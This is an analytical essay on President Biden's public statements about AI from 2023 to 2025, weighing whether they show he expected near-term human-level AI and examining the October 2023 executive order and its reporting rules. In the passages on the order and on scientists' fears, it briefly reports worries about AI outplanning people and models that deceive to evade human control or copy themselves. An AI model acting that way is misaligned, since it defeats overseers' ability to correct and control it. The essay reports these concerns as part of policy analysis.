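# President Biden's own statements on the pace and stakes of AI, 2023–2025

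## What Biden's statements are and what they are compared with

Joe Biden was president of the United States from January 2021 to January 2025, the years in which chatbots such as ChatGPT brought artificial intelligence (AI) into everyday use. Between April 2023 and the end of his term he spoke about AI to scientists, Air Force cadets, company heads, the United Nations and the American public. He also signed two large executive orders on it, one in October 2023 on safety and security and one in January 2025 on data centers. (An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. A later president can revoke it.)

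Some of his aides have said they expected AI to match people at most mental work within a few years. Did Biden expect that too, or did he see AI mainly as something for government to regulate and for workers to cope with? His own statements are the obvious place to look, though some of them are much better evidence of his beliefs than others. The main ones are these:

| Date | Audience | Occasion |
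|---|---|---|
| April 4, 2023 | His council of science advisers | White House meeting on AI |
| June 1, 2023 | Graduating cadets | Air Force Academy commencement, Colorado |
| June 20, 2023 | Business and academic leaders | Meeting on AI, San Francisco |
| July 21, 2023 | Leaders of seven AI companies | Announcement of the companies' voluntary commitments, White House |
| September 19, 2023 | World leaders | UN General Assembly |
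| October 30, 2023 | Officials, members of Congress, business, labor and civil rights leaders | Signing of the AI executive order, White House |
| September 24, 2024 | World leaders | His last address to the UN General Assembly |
| January 13, 2025 | Diplomats and other officials | Foreign policy speech, State Department |
| January 14, 2025 | Readers of a written release | Executive order on AI data centers |
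| January 15, 2025 | The American public | Farewell address, Oval Office |

AI is the main subject of only half of these statements. At the Air Force Academy, it took up a few sentences of a long speech about service, alliances and Ukraine. The State Department speech reviewed Biden's foreign policy, and the public radio station KIOS (2025) reported it as a mild surprise that he singled out AI, along with climate, as work for his successor to continue.

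### Kinds of statement

Most of the ten are prepared speeches, which a president delivers from a text that his staff drafted. The White House released extracts from the text of the September 2023 UN address. In *Excerpts of Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by President Joe Biden* (2023), Biden tells other nations that America's future "is bound up with yours". According to the transcript, *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2023), he kept the sense but said "bound to yours", then repeated the line for emphasis.

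Staff can coach a president for reporters' questions, but he words the answers himself. When a reporter asked Biden on April 4, 2023, whether he thought AI was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen. It could be" (*Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, 2023). Such answers are rare. Reporters also called out questions on June 20 and October 30, but they asked about his son's guilty plea (*Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), antisemitism and the war in Gaza.

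Signing remarks are what a president says aloud at the ceremony where he signs an order or a law. The transcript for October 30 is Biden's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy…* (2023), and much of its opening is about a new contract for auto workers. The order he then signed is a separate legal document, so its text is not evidence of what he said that afternoon.

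The item for January 14, 2025 is a written statement that the White House issued in Biden's name. His *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) begins in the first person ("I am signing an historic Executive Order"), but a much longer press release further down the same page refers to "President Biden" in the third person. Only the opening might be his own words, and the case for that is weak. The White House (2025) index for January 13 and 14 lists three more statements in his name, on two new ships, the Los Angeles wildfires and student debt, and he is unlikely to have written them all himself. News reports tend to obscure the difference between statements issued in his name and his own words. PBS's *Biden signs executive order that seeks to grow artificial intelligence infrastructure*, for example, introduced a line from the January 14 text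 with "In a statement, Biden said".

People sometimes call a release like that a "signing statement", but strictly the term means a written comment that a president issues when he signs a bill from Congress, usually to record which provisions he thinks are unconstitutional and how his administration will interpret them. The two have different official titles. The October 2023 speech is "Remarks on Signing", while the text issued with a defense bill two months later is Biden's *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023).

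Biden did not mention AI in his signing statements on the 2023 and 2024 defense bills. Of his strict signing statements from these years, these were the most likely to address it, since the annual defense bills are huge and cover military technology. In *Statement from President Joe Biden on H.R. 2670* (2023), dated December 22, he objected to limits on moving detainees out of Guantánamo Bay, demands for sensitive reports, provisions that might constrain him in international negotiations and a rule on military advertising contracts. A year later, in *Statement from President Joe Biden on H.R. 5009* (2024), he repeated the first three objections and added one about medical care for service members' children. The other laws of 2023 and early 2024 in Coherent Babble's *List of Signing Statements* concern the origins of COVID-19, trade with Taiwan and government spending. That list is incomplete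 (it omits the December 2024 defense statement), so he could have mentioned AI in another signing statement. Even if he did not, that would show little about his views on AI, because presidents use these documents for legal objections.

### Whose words they are

A line in a prepared speech may reflect what a speechwriter or policy adviser thought, but Biden chose to say it, and that made it his government's position. The line is good evidence of what he was willing to stand behind in public, but weaker evidence of what he believed apart from the script. If he repeated it for a year and a half to very different audiences, that somewhat strengthens the case that he believed it, though staff also reuse lines.

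Biden's departures from his prepared text are more telling, when anyone can identify them. Sometimes he announced one himself. In his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy in Colorado Springs* (2023), he told the cadets "I hadn't planned on saying this" before describing his son's last days. More often the only clue is how a sentence sounds. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), delivered in July, he predicted more technological change in the coming years than in the last 50, then added that this had been "an astounding revelation to me, quite frankly". That sounds more like Biden than a drafting committee, but whether he improvised it is a guess, because no prepared text of those remarks is at hand to compare.

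Even when Biden speaks off the cuff, he may be reporting someone else's opinion. He told the cadets that he had met "12 leading—no, excuse me—8 leading scientists" in AI, and that some of them were very worried that it could overtake human thinking and planning. The slip suggests that he was speaking from memory. He thought the scientists' worry was worth repeating, but he did not say whether he shared it.

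The public never heard much of what Biden said about AI. Ambrose (2023), in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, reported that his April 4 meeting with the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) was private apart from brief opening remarks. In San Francisco in June, Biden told the experts "I have a lot to learn" and then asked the press to leave. If he asked when human-level AI might arrive, he most likely did so in these private conversations.

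### How the transcripts mark slips

White House stenographers, who are career staff, transcribe a president's remarks. According to the Associated Press article *White House altered record of Biden's 'garbage' remarks despite stenographer concerns* (Madhani and Miller, 2024), a "typer" and a "proofer" prepare the text, their supervisor has to approve any edit, and the finished transcript goes to the National Archives and the public. The article covers a dispute unrelated to AI. In October 2024 the stenographers heard Biden call Donald Trump's "supporters" garbage. After conferring with Biden, the press office published "supporter's" instead, which sounds the same but turned the insult on a single comedian. The supervisor called this a breach of protocol.

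Many speeches have two differing official versions, one from the White House website and one from the government's Compilation of Presidential Documents. In the website's version of his April 4, 2023 remarks, *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023), Biden, who had a cold, breaks off in the middle of the word "bipartisan" and coughs. The compilation leaves out the partial word and has a bracketed note that he cleared his throat. It also has "Yes" where the website has "Yeah".

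Both versions generally leave Biden's slips in place and add the word his staff say he meant in brackets. The website has him praising "responsible AI innovention [innovation]" in July 2023. The compilation often labels the bracket "White House correction", as when Biden told the United Nations that institutions must "keep peace" with the world and the bracket supplies "pace". At the October signing, he got one of his favorite lines backwards, the one that ranks the power of America's example above the example of its power, and two brackets correct it. None of these corrections changes a claim about AI.

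The exact wording of quick asides is less certain, so it would be unwise to rest an argument on it. Biden opened the July 2023 event with a joke that the White House version gives as "If any of you think I'm Abe Lincoln, blame it on the AI." Rev's commercial transcript, *President Biden Delivers Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Transcript* (2023), gives it as "Any mistake I make, blame it on the AI."

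### AGI and the short-timeline view

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can. Some speakers use stricter or looser definitions, which matter when an argument depends on the difference. A program that beats every human at chess is not AGI, and neither is one that fakes a voice well enough to fool a family, because each does only one kind of task.

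The short-timeline view is the belief that AGI, or something close to it, is likely within a few years, which for Biden's period means roughly the late 2020s. The view combines a capability and a date. Someone who is sure that machines will one day outthink people but expects it in 2080 does not hold this view, nor does someone who expects AI that falls well short of AGI to upend the economy in the next five years.

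### Four questions for every statement

1. Does it name a capability? "AI will transform our lives" does not. The scientists' worry about AI overtaking human thinking and planning does.
2. Does it give a date? The date has to belong to the capability. Biden's comparison of the coming years with the last 50 has a span of years in it, but the span belongs to technological change in general.
3. What harm does it fear? Faked recordings, biased hiring software and lost privacy were all possible with the AI of 2023. People losing control of systems more able than themselves would need something much stronger.
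4. What remedy does it ask for? Labels on AI-made video answer a problem that already exists. Safety tests for the most powerful models are harder to read, since people who expect AGI soon want them and so do people who only fear a better cyberattack.

Biden's farewell address is a fair test because its language is so strong. In the passage that ABC 17 News quoted, he called AI "the most consequential technology of our time, perhaps of all time". The only use he named was helping to end cancer, which would be remarkable but is not the same as being able to do most mental work. He gave no date. He feared for rights, privacy, work and national defense, and he asked for safeguards and for America to lead China. The passage is consistent both with expecting AGI by 2028 and with thinking AGI is a fantasy.

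Biden often pressed for rules on AI quickly, but that doesn't by itself show that he thought something enormous was about to arrive. From his April 2023 remarks onward, he pointed to social media, a powerful technology that had already harmed young people because nobody had put safeguards in place. If that is the lesson, the time for rules is early, whatever AI later becomes. Uncertainty can also be a reason to act quickly. In his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2024), Biden called for an "equally urgent effort" on AI safety moments after saying that "nothing is certain about how AI will evolve".

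Biden's vocabulary is also a poor gauge of his alarm about AI, because he used the same phrases for other subjects too. At the October 2023 signing he called the moment "a genuine inflection point in history". He had already told the cadets that the world stood at an inflection point, using a professor's image of a car at 60 miles an hour whose driver suddenly turns the wheel, and he told the United Nations that 1972 had been one too. In January 2025, in Roll Call's *Joe Biden Discusses His Foreign Policy Record at the State Department* (2025), he conceded that he had said it "many times". Both at the Academy and at the United Nations in 2023, he used a stronger phrase, "existential threat", for climate change but not for AI, which he mentioned in both speeches.

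A statement counts as real evidence for the short-timeline view only if it passes both of the first two questions, by describing a broad capability and giving a near date for it. A statement that fails them is weaker evidence against the view, because Biden could have believed something he never put in a speech. Presidents have reasons to keep a forecast to themselves, such as the fear of alarming people or of looking foolish if it turns out wrong.

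## Remarks to scientists, cadets and company heads, April to July 2023

In early April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an aide typed prompts into it in the Oval Office while Biden watched. The aide asked for a summary of a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware, in the form of a Bruce Springsteen song. The result wowed Biden, Diamond reported in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a CNN article from that June. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs, and at the end Biden reminded his staff that AI should be a top priority.

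### April 4: "It could be"

On April 4, Biden told his science council that AI could help with disease and climate change but carried risks to society, the economy and national security. He named privacy, bias and disinformation as specific problems. He wanted companies to make sure their products were safe before releasing them and AI systems to have protections from the start, as his administration had proposed in its "AI bill of rights" the previous October. He also repeated his State of the Union request for a law to limit the personal data that companies collect, ban advertising targeted at children and make companies put health and safety first.

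That law would have made sense even without chatbots. Other governments had similar worries. Italy had just temporarily blocked ChatGPT over data privacy, Fortune (2023) reported, and European lawmakers were negotiating limits on high-risk AI products.

The reporter who then asked whether AI was dangerous may have been thinking of something bigger. About a week earlier, as VentureBeat noted, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had signed an open letter proposing a six-month pause on large-scale AI development. Biden answered "It could be," which could refer to biased software or to the end of the world. The next question was about Donald Trump's indictment, and Biden did not elaborate. He probably hadn't made up his mind about the short-timeline view, though he may have already held it and been very guarded in talking about it.

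By May 4, Biden sounded surer that AI posed a danger. That day he dropped in on Vice President Kamala Harris's meeting with the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in the Roosevelt Room. "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," he told them, according to the Associated Press, adding that he hoped they could "educate us" on how best to protect society. He did not specify the danger in the part of his remarks that the public heard. According to the White House (2023) account, he stressed that companies must make sure their products are safe before release, as he had on April 4.

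### June 1: the eight scientists

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement. According to Fox News, it called for the world to make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise' but comes with* (2023).

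The argument had been going on for weeks by then. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern AI, had left Google at the start of May to speak freely about AI's dangers. Some people who studied AI's existing harms thought he had his priorities wrong. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told reporters that he was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off" (Fortune (2023)). Biden's April 4 list was much closer to Mitchell's concerns than to Hinton's.

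A reporter raised the extinction statement at the last White House briefing before the Academy speech. John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, replied that the government took the issue "extremely seriously" and that AI held both promise and peril. The idea of AI outdoing humanity was therefore already in the news when Biden got to Colorado the next day.

In the speech, Biden first raised AI as a military matter. He told the cadets that the pace of change was accelerating, and named AI and 3D printing as technologies that "could change the character of conflict itself". He then mentioned his meeting with the eight scientists and said, "Some are very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning." He said the country had "a lot to deal with" but also "an incredible opportunity". In the next paragraph he turned to the new B-21 bomber.

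That sentence is the closest Biden came to describing AGI before these four audiences. It covers thinking and planning, which make up much of desk work, rather than a single field such as cancer research or fake voices. "Overtake" means surpassing human ability as well as assisting it.

But he gave no date. He said "can", so the scientists were worried about a possibility, and only "some" of the eight were. Someone could have passed on the same worry whether they expected AGI before the next election or in fifty years.

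News reports often dropped these qualifications. Fox News correctly reported that Biden told the graduates what scientists were warning about. The Washington Examiner (2023) quoted him accurately, but its opening presented the warning as his own and added "one day". Twelve days after the speech, the Greek news site Protothema, in *Not impressed by AI*, described him as "predicting" that AI could overtake human thinking "in the not-so-distant future", though he had made no such prediction. VOA's *Biden Delivers Sober Warning to Air Force Academy Graduates* (2023) covered the speech without mentioning AI.

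Biden did not name the eight, and their identity remains unclear. He placed the meeting in the Oval Office, which counts against the science council (he met them in the State Dining Room) and the company heads (the Roosevelt Room). He could not have been referring to his meeting with eight experts in San Francisco on June 20, which took place nearly three weeks after the speech. Hinton is an obvious guess, because the White House was reportedly among those seeking his help in early May (Fortune, 2023), but no evidence places him at the meeting. Biden did see other experts privately that spring. Engadget's *President Biden meets with AI tech leaders in San Francisco* mentioned several reported meetings with specialists and technical advisers.

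Scientists disagreed sharply about how close such AI was, so it would help to know when the worried ones expected it. If they expected it by 2030, Biden had heard the short-timeline view directly from people he took seriously, but if they meant the middle of the century, he may not have.

AI did not come up at the White House press briefing the next day, and nobody asked for an explanation of the remark. Rev's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre 6/02/23 Transcript* (2023) covers about 50 minutes. Reporters asked about two other moments from the Academy trip, Biden's fall over a sandbag on the stage and his confidence that Sweden would join NATO. Most of the rest of the briefing was about the deal to raise the government's debt limit.

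### June 8: the worry again

Biden returned to the scientists' worry at more length a week later, at a White House press conference with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (*The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, 2023). A BBC reporter had asked why Biden wouldn't agree to a full trade deal with Britain. Biden talked about minerals and batteries, then moved on to cooperation over AI and kept coming back to it. He recalled meeting about 13 leaders in AI, "the very architects of this", who were "very concerned about it getting out of hand". He said some people in the industry were worried that a machine might "begin to think for itself, not need to be programmed". He acknowledged, "I know it sounds like science fiction, but it is close to science fiction".

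This is better evidence of what was on his mind than the line to the cadets. The question was about trade, so he had no need to discuss machines thinking for themselves, and the sentences wander too much for a speechwriter to have written them. He also gave his own view, doubting that human history had ever seen a potential technological change as fundamental as AI, and twice called it "staggering".

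But Biden now described the capability more vaguely, and he still gave no date for it. A machine that thinks for itself need not think better than people do, and in one sense chatbots already aren't programmed step by step, since they learn from examples. He attributed the worry to scientists on June 1 and to "leaders in the industry" on June 8, which sounds more like the company heads he had met in May. The count also went from 12 to 8 to 13, so he may have been confusing several meetings.

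Biden put no date on the danger he described, though he could easily have found one. That same week Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on AI, had warned that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans". Sunak, asked about risks like this, told an interviewer that he wasn't going to get into "scaremongering" (LBC). Clifford's warning was about what AI might make possible, not AGI, but it put a near date on a very large danger.

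The remedy he mentioned was also oddly small. He said AI could do "great damage if it's not controlled", then called for watermarks on everything AI produces, admitting that he was overstating it. A watermark tells people that a picture is fake, but it would do nothing about a machine that had begun to think for itself. He also proposed an international effort led by Britain that autumn, which was more in proportion to the fear, though he did not say what the countries should agree on. A few minutes later he placed global warming above AI, calling it the "single most consequential threat to humanity".

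### June 20: "a lot to learn"

The meeting at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco gave Biden a different set of advisers. The official list, in Gangitano (2023), *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023*, has eight outside experts:

- Tristan Harris, of the Center for Humane Technology
- Jim Steyer, founder of the children's media group Common Sense Media
- Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist
- Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI
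- Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI
- Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist
- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI
- Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy

No current head of a large technology company was there. The end note to the official transcript names the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, but only because Biden referred to his meeting with them in May.

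Several guests were known as critics of the big technology companies, and two had ties to Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran Biden's AI policy. Reed had advised Steyer's group and helped set up Harris's, according to the profile *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. The Los Angeles Times reported that on the same visit, a day earlier, Biden had also attended a fundraiser co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI who sat on Microsoft's board.

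In public, Biden gave a longer version of his April remarks. He mentioned existing uses of AI, such as searching the internet and steering drivers around traffic, and predicted that it would change how people teach and learn. He compared the next ten years of technological change with the last 50. The risks he named were again privacy, bias and disinformation. He did not mention the scientists' worry, which he had raised twice that month. After the line about having a lot to learn, he sent the press out, about five minutes after they came in.

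Biden's humility seems to have been real. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* that he told civil society advocates at the hotel, "This is important. Take as long as you need." Reich described him as "very engaged", a remark quoted in the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023), a roundup of press coverage that favors flattering remarks. Afterwards Stanford HAI, which Li helped to lead, urged the administration to put more money into public AI research. It called deepfakes a "very real near-term threat" and warned that heavy-handed rules could prevent lifesaving breakthroughs.

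Biden spoke at two more fundraisers that evening, and the quotations in Gangitano's reports cover China, guns, abortion and, at length, the climate. He did set a deadline on carbon emissions, telling a group of climate donors "We don't have a lot of time" and speaking of getting it right "in the next five years". He had spent the early afternoon with eight AI experts, but AI doesn't appear in the quotations from either event. These are only a reporter's selections, though, and the press left the second event before the donors asked their questions.

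### July 21: the seven companies' promises

The voluntary commitments grew out of the May 4 meeting. According to the profile of Reed, the White House told the four company heads to come back in a month with ideas for rules, and Reed's office then worked out with the companies what they would accept. By July the group had grown to seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

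Biden announced the companies' commitments in about six minutes, with their leaders beside him. According to the White House transcript, he said the companies had made three kinds of promise. For safety, they would test their systems' capabilities before release, assess the risks and publish the results. For security, they would protect their models from cyberattack, manage risks to national security and share good practice with each other. To earn trust, they would label content that AI had made or altered, root out bias, strengthen privacy and shield children. They also agreed to look for ways AI could help with problems such as cancer and climate change, and to invest in education and new jobs.

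Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete". Some critics called them toothless, and officials replied that this was as much as anyone could do in a month. The critics had a point, since a voluntary promise carries no penalty of its own. But Biden called the promises a "promising step" and said managing the risks would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". He promised executive action within weeks and said he would work with both parties on legislation. The same day, his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) that the president would ask Congress for more power and money to regulate the industry.

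Biden devoted one sentence to work, saying Americans could see that AI and the pace of innovation "have the power to disrupt jobs and industries". He did not say which jobs or how many, and he said little more about labor until later speeches. Disruption of that kind does not require AGI, because software that drafts passable advertising copy can put copywriters out of work even if it is bad at nearly everything else.

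He also repeated the comparison with the last 50 years, shortening the coming period to "the next 10 years, or even in the next few years". He did not mention machines that overtake human thinking at the event, although several of the people standing next to him ran companies that were trying to build them.

### Social media as the model

On April 4, June 20 and July 21, Biden compared AI to social media in almost the same words. In July he said social media had shown "the harm that powerful technology can do without the right safeguards in place". In April he was more specific, mentioning young people's mental health, self-image and "hopelessness".

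He had held this view of the industry since before ChatGPT. During the 2020 campaign he called for an end to Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and Reed said in the profile that Biden "has never liked" that immunity. In June 2023, Diamond found other White House officials especially mindful of Washington's failure to regulate social media early.

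In the story behind the comparison, a company releases a product to millions of people before anyone understands its effects. The product gradually harms its users while the company earns money from the features that cause the harm. Congress takes years to respond, and by then the product is part of daily life and the company can afford many lobbyists. So companies should have to show that a product is safe before they sell it.

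The comparison with social media works well for most of the risks Biden listed. Biased hiring software, cloned voices and the harvesting of personal data are harms that a company's product does to the public, and they become harder to address once the product is widely used. His proposed remedies also apply to AI, since a limit on data collection would bind a chatbot company as much as a social network.

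The comparison with social media works much less well for the worry he passed on to the cadets. Acting late on social media did harm, but Congress can still pass a privacy law, and a company can still rewrite its software, which won't resist the change. If an AI system could outplan the people in charge of it, a government that acted late might not get another chance. Such a system could also be dangerous before its public release, while it was still inside the company. A ban on advertising to children would do nothing about this problem.

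When Harris and his colleagues visited Reed in the White House that spring, they argued that social media had been a contest with AI, because the feeds run on algorithms that learn how to hold people's attention. "We lost", Harris told him, according to someone who was there. Seen that way, social media is an early and mild case of what the scientists feared, in which people gave a machine a goal, the machine pursued it well, and the results were not what anyone wanted. Harris could have put this to Biden in San Francisco, but Biden never made the argument in public that spring or summer. When he talked about social media, he blamed companies and called for a law.

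Testing models before release addressed the scientists' worry more directly than any other measure Biden had announced or asked for by the end of July. Seven companies had agreed to do it, but no law yet required them to.

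## The speech at the signing of the October 2023 executive order

On October 30, 2023, three months after promising executive action on AI, Biden gave his longest speech on the subject in the East Room of the White House and signed Executive Order 14110. He called the order the most significant action any government had ever taken on AI safety, security and trust. It set more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal entities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024).

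### From the autoworkers to AI

Biden started late and explained that he had just been talking to Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, whose union had reached agreements with Ford, General Motors and Stellantis after a strike. According to the official transcript, the Biden administration's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he listed what the workers had won, including a raise of more than 30 percent and more paid leave. He said "worker power" was critical to building an economy "from the middle out and the bottom up". He then said, "And that brings me to today's announcement," and turned to AI.

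The transition makes AI sound like part of a story about labor, but it is weak evidence that Biden thought of it that way. The auto contract was the news of the day, he had met the strikers on a picket line, and he would probably have mentioned it at any ceremony. He named writers among the workers who had been organizing and bargaining, but didn't mention that AI had been a central dispute in that year's Hollywood strikes. He also spent much less time on AI and jobs than on the auto contract.

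Biden said he already expected technology to change faster than it had in the last 50 years, and that AI would accelerate that change to "warp speed". He gave examples of AI already in use, such as forecasting the weather, helping the Webb space telescope and giving commuters directions that get them home faster.

The first harm Biden raised was social media. He said AI made it more addictive by using teenagers' personal data to work out what would keep them on their devices. In the spring and summer he had treated social media as a warning about what might happen with AI. Now he described it as something AI had already done, which is much closer to the argument Tristan Harris had put to Bruce Reed. Biden drew the same lesson as before: "It must be governed."

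### The five points

Biden's first point was that very powerful AI might threaten national security or public safety, raise chemical, biological and nuclear risks, or help hackers break into the software "that makes our society run". He said companies would have to tell the government about their largest systems and share test results. The Department of Energy would check AI for weapons risks, and the Defense and Homeland Security departments would develop stronger cyber defenses.

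The text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), goes into more detail than Biden's speech. Agencies that fund biology research would have to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Department of Energy's AI evaluation tools also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do, so whoever drafted that line expected AI to become noticeably more capable soon.

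The second point, trust, was about deepfakes. Biden said people were already using fake audio and video to smear reputations, spread false news and commit fraud, and that a swindler with three seconds of someone's voice could trick that person's relatives into sending money. His remedy was to label AI-made content, using watermarking standards that the Commerce Department would help develop. Then, he said, when your relatives heard your voice on the phone, "they'll know it's really you".

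That was a big overpromise. The order gave Commerce 240 days to report on labeling methods and another 180 to write guidance, but it did not require any private company to label anything. Firms could ignore the industry guidance, as Zahn (2023) explained for ABC News in *Biden executive order imposes new rules for AI*. A swindler would use software that adds no label. Even the guidance on how federal agencies should label their own material wasn't due until about June 2025.

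Biden's third topic was rights. He said AI put privacy at greater risk and could lead to discrimination in decisions about housing, benefits and jobs. He promised better privacy technology, best practices for criminal justice, and clear guidance for landlords, federal contractors and federal programs. He also promised federal investigations of civil rights violations "when appropriate".

These harms already existed, and some critics thought the remedies were too soft. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, told NPR (2023) that AI hiring was already standard practice, but the order did not specifically mandate enforcement against discrimination in it. Boak and O'Brien (2023) noted in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* that the European Union was about to ban police from using real-time facial recognition in public, while Biden appeared only to be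 asking agencies to review how they used AI.

The fourth point covered consumers and workers. On consumers, Biden talked mostly about benefits for patients, such as cancer drugs that work better and cost less, though he also promised a program to keep AI in health care from doing harm. He warned that employers might use AI to "shortchange" workers and that AI might disrupt their jobs. He said he would defend workers' rights to a fair wage and to organize, and that he had asked for a report on AI and the labor market.

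The order gave the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers 180 days to write that report. It gave the Labor Department the same time to write best practices for employers and to examine whether unemployment insurance and other programs could help with "possible future AI-related disruptions". Someone who thought AI would soon do most office work would probably have sounded more worried than Biden did. But Biden couldn't pay for a large new benefit for laid-off workers without Congress, and checking whether unemployment insurance would be enough is a sensible first step whatever one expects of AI.

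In his last point, American leadership, Biden described hardly any harm, except perhaps the risk that the United States might fall behind. He said foreign leaders kept asking him, "Will the United States lead?" He promised to attract top talent and work with allies, and he mentioned a code of conduct for AI that the Group of Seven wealthy democracies had just published. The order's measures on this point included faster visas for AI experts, shared computing resources for researchers and joint technical standards.

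Biden then said that the order was not enough and that "we need Congress to act". He thanked Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, for developing AI legislation and said he would meet Schumer's bipartisan group the next day. The only measures he described were the privacy and advertising rules he had been requesting since before April. He did not ask Congress to write the safety reports into law.

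### What companies had to "prove"

Biden made his boldest claim in his first point, saying the order would make companies "prove—prove—that their most powerful systems are safe" before anyone could use them. They would share "rigorous independent test results" to show that the systems posed no risk to national security or safety. Taken literally, this sounds like drug approval, where a company has to satisfy a regulator before selling a new drug.

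Section 4.2 of the order did not set up anything like that. It told the Commerce Department to make companies report on:

- any very powerful models they were training or planning to train, and how they protected the training from attack
- who held the weights of those models (the numbers that determine what a model does, which a thief could copy), and how the company guarded them
- how the models did in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and what the company had done to make them safer

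No official had to approve a model before its release. Section 4.2 of the order set no standard that a model had to meet, gave nobody the power to block a release, and did not tie the reports to a release date. It also didn't require independent tests. Until the government published its testing guidance, a company had to report the results of "any" tests it had conducted on certain dangers, so a company that had run none would have had no results to report.

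The White House encouraged the stronger interpretation. Its fact sheet for the order, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), said that these measures would make AI systems safe "before companies make them public". Texas Public Radio (2023) reported that companies had to share their results before releasing risky products. Zahn went further, writing that the government could force a company to improve or abandon a product after a worrying test.

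Section 4.2 contains no such power, though the government might have been able to apply pressure less directly. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) cites the analyst Michael Klare, who argued that poor test results might put off big customers such as the Defense Department.

The reporting rule covered "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general-purpose models that are good at seriously dangerous tasks or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

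It is hard to predict whether a model will be able to do such things, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could set a better test. A company had to report a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

*The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, as about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, one chip would take about 1,600 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips would take about two months, or longer in practice because chips rarely run at top speed. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters themselves.

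Almost no model of the time had reached the main threshold. In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to companies that it thought were developing or planning models that would, and that September it proposed making the reports quarterly. It wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the limits for models and clusters. So the rule was mainly about future models rather than the chatbots people were using when Biden gave his speech.

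The rule also went further than the July promises, which were mostly about testing models before release. Under the rule, the government would hear about a very capable system during training or earlier.

In the speech, Biden promised a stronger remedy than the order he signed, but he described a milder danger than the order covered. He warned about AI "in the wrong hands". The order also covered models that might deceive people to escape their control, and it called for any test results on "self-replication or propagation", meaning a model's ability to copy and spread itself. Such a model could be dangerous no matter who used it. Biden had relayed a similar worry in June, about AI "getting out of hand", but he left this danger out of his longest speech on the subject.

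### The Defense Production Act

To make the reports compulsory, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed in the first months of the Korean War and which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. He told the audience that the government uses it "in the most urgent of moments", such as mobilizing for war or developing COVID vaccines, and that his order would use "the same authority".

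The AI order used the same law, but a different part of it. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the act's main power is in Title I, which lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other customers, make the company accept contracts and decide who gets scarce materials. The government used those powers to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. Biden's order relied on Title VII, which lets the government collect information and which the Commerce Department also uses for ordinary surveys of industry.

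In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its AI on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and called Biden's use of the act "far more modest".

The choice of law is weak evidence of how high Biden thought the stakes were. Congress had passed no law on AI safety, so his lawyers had to use an existing one, and this act let the government demand information from companies. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that he had stretched the act beyond its text and history. The Commerce Department later defended its use on fairly mundane grounds. It said that military suppliers were coming to depend on AI, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and whether enemies could use them to build weapons.

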